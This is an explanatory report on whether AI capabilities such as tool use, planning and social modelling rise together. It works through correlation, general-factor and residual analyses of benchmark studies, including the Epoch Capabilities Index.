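# Whether AI capabilities such as tool use, planning and social modelling occur together

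## What does it mean for capabilities to occur together?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare their systems mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A system that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, and researchers disagree about why. The reason could be a single underlying ability, or common causes such as the size of the systems or developers' habit of working on every skill at once. If abilities rise together, a general test score could serve as a warning of a dangerous capability, meaning one that could enable severe harm, such as skilled hacking or help with biological weapons.

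Psychologists have asked much the same question about people for over a century, and they later began asking it about other animals. Most of the vocabulary comes from psychology.

### Capability, score and profile

A capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin define this more precisely, saying that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not assume that models have intentions. Their running example is a man named Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin has to succeed reliably, because one correct verdict could be luck. Failing in a badly lit room is little evidence that he lacks the skill, because poor light does not take it away.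 He could also judge every vase correctly without having the skill, either because he has memorised these particular vases or because he is picking out the most battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries.

The same applies to language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind today's chatbots. Rewording the instructions can raise or lower a model's scores even though the model itself has not changed. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin also discuss BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its scores fell on examples designed to make those shortcuts fail.

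A score is therefore only evidence about a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a benchmark score as a noisy aggregate and uses the word "capability" only for a pattern of performance that stays stable across many similar tasks. A single wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording or from a marking program that misread the output. A percentage also depends on how hard the tasks were. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use the high jump as an analogy. Knowing that an athlete's limit is two metres helps far more in predicting the next jump than knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts.

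Most capabilities have no benchmark, so testers estimate them indirectly with proxy tests. Harding and Sharadin mention MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions, whose scores testers often use to estimate many narrower skills.

A capability profile lists a system's level on each of several capabilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest building profiles from ten "cognitive faculties" and expressing each level as the share of a human sample that the system outperforms. They keep the profile separate from a system's propensities, which are what it tends to do (for instance, how readily it takes risks) rather than what it can do.

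### Tool use, planning and social modelling

Three capabilities come up again and again in the debate about AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal.

For such an agent, tool use means calling outside software or devices to reach the goal. A simple test would be to look up the populations of two cities with a search engine and divide one by the other with a calculator. For animals, tool use means using an object to act on something else, as when a chimpanzee fishes for termites with a stem.

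Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out in advance what they will lead to. Burnell and colleagues describe it as building a tree of possible decisions and pruning the bad branches. In a typical task, the system is given a pile of coloured blocks and a target order, and must list every move before any block is moved.

Social modelling is representing what other agents believe, want and will do. Psychologists call much of this theory of mind. A post by Kozzy Voudouris for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge describes a well-known test in which a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn without looking inside. Asked what the character thinks is in the bag, several language models correctly answered "chocolate". They gave the same answer when the story made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. Voudouris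 points out that the first result could have come from familiarity with published versions of the story. Those were earlier models, but it is still true that one behaviour can have several explanations, each of which predicts something different about the next case.

A test of one of the three capabilities can also measure another. Burnell and colleagues class tool use with carrying out actions, which they consider at least partly separable from deciding which action to take. Many practical tests of tool use require both, since the agent must choose a long series of calls and make each one correctly. Scores on such a test will correlate with planning scores partly because the test measures planning. Tools can also change what other tests measure. A system with a search engine can look up historical dates, so a history quiz no longer measures its memory.

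### Four different claims

Someone who says that planning and social modelling go together could mean any of the following:

- systems strong in planning tend to be strong in social modelling (correlation);
- a system is equally good at both (an even profile);
- social modelling cannot exist without planning (dependence);
- improving a system's planning improves its social modelling (causal transfer).

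These need different evidence, and the truth of one does not guarantee the others. Five invented systems are enough to show it.

| System | Planning score | Social modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 60 |
| System 2 | 20 | 70 |
| System 3 | 30 | 80 |
| System 4 | 40 | 90 |
| Game engine | 95 | 0 |

Leave the game engine out at first. A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To calculate it, take each system's distance from the average on both tests, multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Then divide by a number that keeps the result within the scale:

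r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two scores, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The planning scores of systems 1 to 4 differ from their average by −15, −5, 5 and 15 points, and the social modelling scores differ from theirs by the same amounts. The products of these paired differences add up to 500 and the divisor is also 500, so the correlation is 1.00, the highest possible. Yet each system scores 50 points higher in social modelling than in planning, so all four profiles are uneven.

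Adding the game engine, a program that plans superbly at its game but has no model of anybody's beliefs, shifts the average planning score to 39 and the average social modelling score to 60. The engine is 56 points above the first average and 60 below the second, so the product of its deviations is −3,360. The sum of the products for all five systems is −3,700, the divisor is about 4,701, and the correlation is −0.79, even though the scores of Systems 1 to 4 haven't changed. A rank correlation, which uses each system's place in the order instead of its score, is less sensitive to one extreme case, but it also drops, from 1.00 to 0.00.

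The size of a correlation between capabilities depends on which systems are sampled. Research on people usually samples a population, such as the pupils of a school. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues note in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) that AI has no natural population of this kind. Anyone can add copies of a narrow specialist to the sample, and with enough copies the ordinary systems become the outliers. A correlation reported for "AI systems" therefore describes the particular systems sampled, and a sample of chatbots will give a different figure from one that includes chess programs.

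Evenness is also hard to judge because it requires a common scale. The social modelling test in the table may have been easier. If 50 points are subtracted from every score on it, Systems 1 to 4 have perfectly even profiles, while their correlation stays at 1.00. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues remark that scores on different tasks are almost never directly comparable. Burnell and colleagues propose comparison with people, which is one way to provide a common scale, though a profile that is even by human standards could be uneven by some other standard.

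One capability can depend on another without the reverse being true. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of an animal or machine that must recognise food before it can find any, but may recognise food and still fail to find it. In the table, the game engine plans without social modelling, so planning does not require social modelling. Social modelling may still require planning, since every system in the table with some social modelling also has some planning. A single counterexample can disprove a claim of dependence, but a survey of existing systems cannot prove one, because a system that would be a counterexample may not have been built yet.

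Experiments can go further, and *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes a method. Researchers list the prerequisites of a task, such as identifying the objects in a picture before answering a question about them. They measure the model's success without help, then with correct answers to the prerequisites supplied, then with false ones. In the paper's notation, P(X = 1 | do(A = a)) is the probability of success on task X when the experimenter sets the prerequisites to state a. If supplying correct answers raises the success rate a lot, lacking them was limiting the model's performance. If it hardly helps, the weakness is in the task itself or in a prerequisite the researchers did not list.

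The table does not show whether there is causal transfer, where training one capability improves another. Two capabilities can improve together because of a shared cause, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both grow with age. Planning and social modelling, for example, could both improve whenever a developer trains a bigger model on more data, without either one helping the other. To test for transfer, a researcher has to train one capability, hold the rest of the training constant, and measure the other again.

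### Spearman and the general factor

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman gave statistical form to the idea that mental abilities go together. His subjects included boys at a preparatory school. He had their rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and he tested how well they could tell which of two tones was higher. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of these six measures, using ranks instead of raw scores.

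All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every test in a set correlates positively with every other. Pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a separate musical sense.

Spearman inferred that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each also has something specific to itself. He reached this partly by correcting for measurement errors, which make observed correlations smaller than the true ones. After the correction, what his intelligence gradings had in common correlated at almost exactly 1 with what his sensory tests had in common. The samples were small, with 24 children in a village school and 22 boys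 for the main result at the preparatory school. One version of the correction also gave values of 1.01 and 1.04, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. Spearman wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted the law as general. He also found that closely related subjects shared something extra, since about a quarter of what his two Latin measures had in common was absent from his two French ones.

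Later psychologists called the shared part the general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. They usually find it with factor analysis, which splits each test's variation into a part it shares with the other tests and a part of its own. If every pair of tests in a battery correlated at 0.45, one factor could reproduce the whole pattern and would account for 45% of the variance in scores. Human data are close to this example. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor's share of the variance at 40 to 50%.

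Many studies of AI use a related tool, principal components. The first principal component is a weighted sum of test scores, with the weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. It can capture most of the variation without being a general factor. With the game engine included and both tests put on the same scale, the first component of the five-system table captures 89% of the variance, but its two weights have opposite signs. It therefore separates planners from social modellers, and a high value does not mean that a system is good at both. The component resembles general ability only when all the weights have the same sign, as a positive manifold ensures. Even then, it summarises a pattern in the scores without explaining the pattern's cause, which is disputed separately.

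The factor also describes the sample, not any individual member of it. Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually. He saw no contradiction, because a correlation allows for exceptions and even predicts how many there will be. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly argue that a group of machines with a strong general factor can still contain a few extreme specialists. They also found the reverse among 496 people who attempted 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, yet some individuals very consistently solved the mazes up to a certain difficulty and failed beyond it.

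The choice of sample can also hide a correlation. Tests at Columbia University had shown almost no link between students' course marks and simple mental tests, with an average correlation of 0.06. Spearman mainly blamed hurried testing, but added that universities select their students for ability. People selected this way differ less in ability, which weakens the correlations among their scores. A study of only the best few AI models may have the same problem.

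### Dissociations

Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain injury, look at exceptions instead of averages. They call it a dissociation when one ability is present or strong while another is absent or weak. A patient known as D.F. could not judge the orientation of a slot, but could put a card through it when told to post it like a letter. The game engine, which scores 95 for planning and 0 for social modelling, also shows a dissociation.

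A single system that does well on one test and badly on another does not establish that the two capabilities are separate. The failed test may simply be harder, so that any mild weakness shows up there first. System 1 scores 10 on planning and 60 on social modelling. It looks as if it can model people but cannot plan, though the planning test may just be difficult. A double dissociation, which is a pair of systems with opposite patterns, rules out this explanation. The game engine beats System 4 at planning and loses to it at social modelling, and no difference in difficulty between the tests can produce that reversal. No two of Systems 1 to 4 form such a pair, because whichever is better at one test is also better at the other.

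A double dissociation shows that two abilities can vary separately, but not that they usually do. They can still be highly correlated across a large sample if such dissociations are rare.

### Compensation and weakest links

Whether an uneven capability profile matters depends on how a task combines the capabilities it needs. In some tasks, strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another, as when a student with a poor memory passes an open-ended exam by reasoning well. In a weakest-link task, an agent fails if any one of the needed capabilities is too low, however high the others are. For example, an agent negotiating a contract over several weeks may need both a plan and a fair idea of what the other side wants, and it will fail if it misreads every reply, even if its plan is excellent.

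The five systems rank differently on the two kinds of task. If planning and social modelling count equally and can offset each other, the average of the two scores is a sensible measure, and the game engine comes third with 47.5, ahead of System 2 (45) and System 1 (35). If the weaker capability limits performance on the task, the lower score is the one that matters, and the engine comes last with 0, behind System 1 with 10.

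Prunty and colleagues faced this distinction when they matched AI systems to office work. They had employees rate how important each capability was for their tasks, and used the ratings as weights. The resulting score measures how well a system fits the capabilities that matter most, but they note that it does not test whether the system meets the minimum the task demands. Setting minimums would have meant grading the demands of many individual pieces of work, which they judged impractical, so they recommend using the scores to choose which systems to pilot, not to replace the pilot.

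Burnell and colleagues lean towards the weakest-link view. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one of their ten faculties to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, though they say the link between each faculty and practical performance still needs empirical work. An average over many benchmarks lets strengths compensate for weaknesses, whatever the task. It can therefore keep rising even if the capability that limits a system on a weakest-link task doesn't improve.

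## How strongly do test scores correlate across language models?

The more closely scores on different benchmarks correlate across models, the less information an average of them loses. Since 2023, several groups have measured these correlations in samples of 8 to 5,452 models. Nearly all the correlations are positive, and on average they are stronger than those between mental tests in people. The groups disagree about how many underlying dimensions explain the scores, largely because they chose different tests and models.

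### The first two studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first analysis of this kind, three years before the proposal on ten cognitive faculties. It used published results for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a collection of language tasks. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023, and the largest had over a thousand times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as the smallest.

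The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. A few pairs correlated at or just below zero, so the tasks did not quite form a positive manifold, in which every pair correlates positively. For example, a test of truthful answering and a test of grammar correlated at −0.05.

Anyone who runs a factor analysis has to decide how many factors to look for. Burnell and colleagues used a procedure that balances fit against simplicity, and it favoured three. They named the factors after the tasks most closely tied to each:

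- comprehension, such as summarising a news article or answering questions about a passage;
- language modelling, which is predicting the next word of ordinary text;
- reasoning, such as school mathematics problems and abstract patterns.

Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, with comprehension accounting for the most, at 33%. The authors concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, which did not have this training, scored among the highest at predicting text but were mediocre at reasoning.

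Twenty-nine language models is a small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, using a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, sorted the tasks into nearly the same three groups.

Ilić and Gignac used far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Many were near-copies, which would have distorted the correlations, so the researchers removed models with almost identical scores or very similar names until 591 remained. Looser removal rules, which left larger samples, gave much the same results.

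All the correlations among their 12 tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. The researchers had expected a general factor with four narrower abilities beneath it (reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematics), but that model produced impossible values. A simpler model, with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, fitted acceptably once they allowed three pairs of very similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

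The average correlation of 0.73 is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people, but part of the gap comes from the length and similarity of the tests. Some of the AI tests had thousands of questions, far more than people could answer before tiring, so chance affected the scores very little. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63. Nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, and its three composites of general and professional knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. Verbal tests for people, which are a fairer comparison, correlate at about 0.55 to 0.60.

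### Why the two studies found different structures

The raw correlations differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares the two averages, 0.56 and 0.73. Both are higher than the usual correlation between human test scores.

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe shared variation. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate with one another. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. These correlations reflect anything that improves a model across the board. Ilić and Gignac instead used a separate factor for the shared variation and the narrower factor for what remained. Many sets of scores can be described either way.

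The choice of tests matters more. HELM included four direct tests of how well a model predicts or judges ordinary text. These tests are the core of the language modelling factor, and they correlated only weakly with most of the reasoning tasks. Ilić and Gignac had no such tests, so their analysis could not have found that factor even if their models differed in it.

The choice of models also affected the results. The 2023 sample included models with and without instruction tuning. The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so mixing them with untuned models increased the separation between the two factors. The separation might have been much smaller in a sample of only instruction-tuned models. The 2024 sample was mostly small open models, with a median of about 7 billion parameters.

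Later work on larger collections confirms that test scores have a simpler structure when the tests cover only school and university subjects than when they include very different tasks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) counts the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance in scores. Two are enough for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, but eight are needed for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards.

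### Measurements on recent models

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, calculated the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, using the models tested on both. The median was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another coding benchmark does.

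These figures rest on only 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both numbers), and some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. If two rankings of five models are identical except that two neighbours are swapped, the correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.90, so individual values are rough. Epoch AI also notes that benchmarks whose results span many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

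*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. Only one factor was stronger than random data would produce, and it accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a high loading, or correlation with the factor. The loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two tests of agents using software tools had loadings of 0.82 and 0.83, in the same range as the written exams.

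Other recent samples give similar figures:

- In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, although two more are stronger than chance would produce.
- Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested models in Danish on eight tasks, including questions from the Danish citizenship test, and the first principal component captured 75% of the variance.
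- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 54 benchmarks with the models working as agents. Across eight models that used the same harness, the software through which a model runs commands and sees the results, the first component captured 73.7%.

Every correlation between test scores in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) is positive, but one, between a coding test and a knowledge test, is only 0.04.

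The percentages are not strictly comparable because a principal component, unlike a factor, also includes some of the variance specific to each test. For ten tests that all correlate at 0.45, the first principal component would capture (1 + 9 × 0.45) / 10, or about 51% of the variance, against 45% for a single factor. Small samples also inflate the first component's share. Scores from eight models have at most eight components, so the first would capture at least an eighth of the variance even if the scores were random. The result for agents is far above that minimum, but it comes from very few models.

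Some of the variation in agents' scores also comes from the harness, the software around the model. When the Harbor analysis included all 16 combinations of model and harness, the first component's share fell to 67.1%. A second component, which the paper attributes to the harness, captured 10.1%.

Hiding some scores and trying to predict them is a more demanding check. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, less than a quarter of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They kept only one version of each model and each benchmark, since near-duplicates would make prediction too easy. Given a model's results on five well-chosen benchmarks, their method predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 percentage points.

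Those five benchmarks were chosen from the same data used to test them, which makes the predictions look more accurate. A second test therefore predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from data that predated each release, again starting from five known scores. The median error rose only to 4.83 points, though half of the predictions missed by more than that. Public scores are also a selective sample, because developers decide which results to publish. Still, a handful of results evidently contains most of the information in a long list of published scores. Two numbers per model predicted the hidden scores better than one, so the general dimension does not fully explain the scores.

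### What happens with tests made for people

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that scores on the ten standard benchmarks correlate partly because the benchmarks measure much the same thing. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on people and gave them to ten models. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of patterns and supplies the missing pattern. In a spatial working memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker must discover a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes without warning.

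The average score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on standard benchmarks, so models that did well on one set generally did well on the other. The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. Qwen3-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved 49% of these puzzles, while GPT-5 solved 28% and guessing would have scored 12.5%. Scores on the puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, though only six models had taken both.

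These correlations are imprecise because they come from only ten models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97 for the observed correlation of 0.86, and from about −0.57 to 0.68 for the observed correlation of 0.09. The image result suggests that the general factor may not extend to every kind of test, but it is too uncertain to establish a separate ability.

The models struggled mostly with images, and did better with text than with pictures on all three tests. People did the opposite on Raven's matrices, averaging 81% with pictures and about 44% with text. On the memory test, people did almost perfectly once they could see a record of their earlier moves, so their main problem had been remembering. The models had that record throughout, but several still failed the harder image version almost completely.

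### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

If one dimension captures most of the variation, a single number could summarise each model's performance, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. Averaging each model's scores doesn't work because models are tested on different benchmarks. An old model with results only on easy benchmarks could have a higher average than a new model with results only on hard ones.

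Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with a method similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. The method estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

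where e is about 2.718. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. It approaches 100% as the model pulls ahead of the benchmark and 0% as it falls behind. The slope determines how fast this happens. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
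|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For the lower left figure, the model is 4.6 points above the difficulty. Multiplying by 0.08 gives 0.368, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)) is 0.59. ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so its scores differ sharply between models near its difficulty but differ little among very strong or very weak models.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks' scales. Suppose that two tests both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, which by the formula puts B about 20 points above A. B scores 12% on the hard test, so that test must be about 20 points above B. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. C is therefore about 40 points above A, although they took no test in common.

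The calculation relies on B's ability being equally relevant to both tests. If the easy test is about history and B is unusually good at history, B will seem further ahead of A than it is in general, and C will be rated too high. In the real index, many models connect the benchmarks, so these errors partly cancel out.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that bring the predicted scores close to the observed ones. The current version uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate. The formula does not determine the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch therefore fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

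Before analysing the scores, Epoch AI rescales them to account for guessing. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 25% becomes zero and 70% becomes 60%. Epoch also corrects for known mistakes in a benchmark's questions and uses each model's best result across different settings. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and reports the index for 264 models.

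The ECI is weak evidence for a general factor because Ho and colleagues assumed one in its formula. They write that a single number cannot capture a model's capabilities cleanly, and that they chose it for simplicity. The formula's accuracy in predicting actual scores is more informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

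They also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take a person. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where the estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for single benchmarks was 62%. Epoch has since added the time horizons to the ECI, so repeating the check on the current version would be partly circular. The median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and its own benchmarks is also partly circular, because the ECI is calculated from them.

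Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can have a low ECI and still be excellent in its field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does mathematics as well as would be expected of a model with a general index of 160.

### What the tests cover

The general factor can only reflect abilities that somebody has tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) groups the ECI's benchmarks into five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also collected scores mostly for mathematics, coding, knowledge and agents using tools. These are skills that developers sell and that a program can often mark.

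Tool use is therefore well represented, and planning is tested indirectly through long agentic tasks. Social modelling is not among the five clusters. Some benchmarks partly test it, since a question about a story can depend on what a character knows, but those scores also reflect reading and memory. Physical action is also missing. Epoch's list includes questions about physical situations in words or pictures, but a model can answer them without controlling a robot or handling an object.

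The earlier studies had similar gaps. Ilić and Gignac did not test spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, which are standard in human intelligence tests, and they warned that this probably made their general factor look stronger. A correlation of 0.68 between benchmark categories therefore describes how scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning rise and fall together. Tests designed to measure social modelling would be needed to show how closely it correlates with these abilities.

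## What differences between models remain beneath the general factor?

If a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in test scores, part of the remaining 25% is noise, such as the effect of lucky guesses. The rest comes from real differences between models, so two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. The difference that appears most often is between performance on agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software, and performance on tests of knowledge or mathematics. Most other differences depend heavily on the choice of tests, models and statistical method.

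### Subtracting the general factor

To study the differences that remain, researchers give each model a general score, usually its value on the first principal component. They use that score to predict the model's result on each test, then subtract the prediction from the actual result to get a residual. If a model is predicted to get 60% on a coding test and gets 66%, its residual is +6 points. Two tests have positively correlated residuals when models that do better than expected on one also tend to do better than expected on the other.

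Subtracting the general score from each test score creates negative correlations by itself. Suppose there are only two tests, and the general score is a model's average on them. A model that scores 70 in coding and 60 in mathematics averages 65, so its residuals are +5 and −5. Every other model's residuals will also be equal and opposite, so the correlation between the coding and mathematics residuals will be −1 regardless of the models' abilities.

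The effect weakens as the number of tests grows. With K tests, each model's residuals still add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero too. If every test's residuals have the same variance s², then

0 = K s² + K(K − 1) r̄ s²

where r̄ is the average correlation between residuals. Solving for it gives r̄ = −1/(K − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests and −0.09 for twelve. A principal component with nearly equal weights gives nearly the same result.

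Neuroscientists have the same problem when they subtract the brain's average signal from each region's signal. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* describes simulations in which this step produced negative correlations absent from the original data. For AI tests, a residual correlation of −0.25 among five benchmarks is therefore not evidence of a trade-off. A clearly positive residual correlation is more informative, because the subtraction tends to make these correlations negative.

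### Agentic tasks, vision and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal components to the data behind the ECI, the single capability score fitted from many benchmarks. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its weights were positive. The second was only about as large as random data could produce. These are its largest weights:

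| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a desktop computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will fall in a picture | −0.28 |
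| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 the lowest. GPT-5's low value means that it did less well on agentic tasks, relative to vision and mathematics, than its general level would predict, not that it was bad at them.

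Epoch AI thinks the component reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, but its handling of missing data may have exaggerated the pattern. A model needed only eight benchmark scores to be included, and Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, these estimates make the family look more uniform than it is.

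Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, avoided the problem by using only complete data, from a leaderboard that had run the same 12 benchmarks on 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. Zhu fixed a rule for how many factors to keep before the analysis, and only one factor met it, so the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

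Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, corresponding roughly to agentic work, academic knowledge and hard physics reasoning. To test whether they carried any information, Zhu left out each work benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. With linear methods, which gave the most accurate predictions, using three factors instead of one reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the scores' variance is 1.

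This gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees. The three factors also improved linear predictions of the other eight benchmarks, so the information they add extends beyond agentic work. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise found that two numbers per model predict hidden scores better than one.

Models can differ in agentic ability even within a single subject. *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026) compares how well models answer mathematics problems with how well they perform the agentic skills involved in solving such problems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar final-answer scores but clearly different agentic scores. GLM-4.7 did very well on final answers but poorly on the core agentic skills. These comparisons cover selected models, so they show that such gaps exist but not how common they are.

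### Reasoning and execution

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, makes the strongest claims about specialisation. Its data cover 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the possible scores available. The main analysis uses the 19 models that have results on all five of these tests:

- MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects;
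- GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems in words;
- MATH, a set of competition problems;
- HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs;
- GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test.

The first component captured 90% of the variance and weighted the five tests almost equally. After subtracting it, Krakauer found that seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The paper concludes that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities, but the average is not evidence for this, because subtracting an equally weighted component from five tests would by itself give an average of −0.25.

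MATH and GPQA Diamond had a residual correlation of +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of +0.53. Krakauer calls the first pair a reasoning cluster and the second an execution cluster, since arithmetic and short programs mostly require carrying out known procedures. Residual correlations between the clusters were strongly negative, reaching −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond.

These clusters also appear when Krakauer removes only the effect of release date and leaves the general factor in, so subtracting the general factor did not create them. GSM8K and HumanEval then correlate at 0.90 and MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at only 0.47.

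There is a simpler explanation for the clusters, which is that two of the tests are easy and two are hard. Take three models that differ in a single ability, with capability scores of 120, 140 and 160, and use the ECI's formula with a slope of 0.1 for both tests:

| Model's capability | Easy test (difficulty 125) | Hard test (difficulty 155) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 38% | 3% |
| 140 | 82% | 18% |
| 160 | 97% | 62% |

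The easy test mostly separates the weak model from the middle one, and the hard test mostly separates the middle model from the strong one. Their correlation is therefore 0.86 instead of 1.00, even though both tests measure the same ability. Two easy tests would agree more closely with each other than with a hard one, so they would look like a cluster once the general factor is subtracted. Clusters in real data, such as Krakauer's, could come partly from this effect and partly from a true difference between reasoning and execution.

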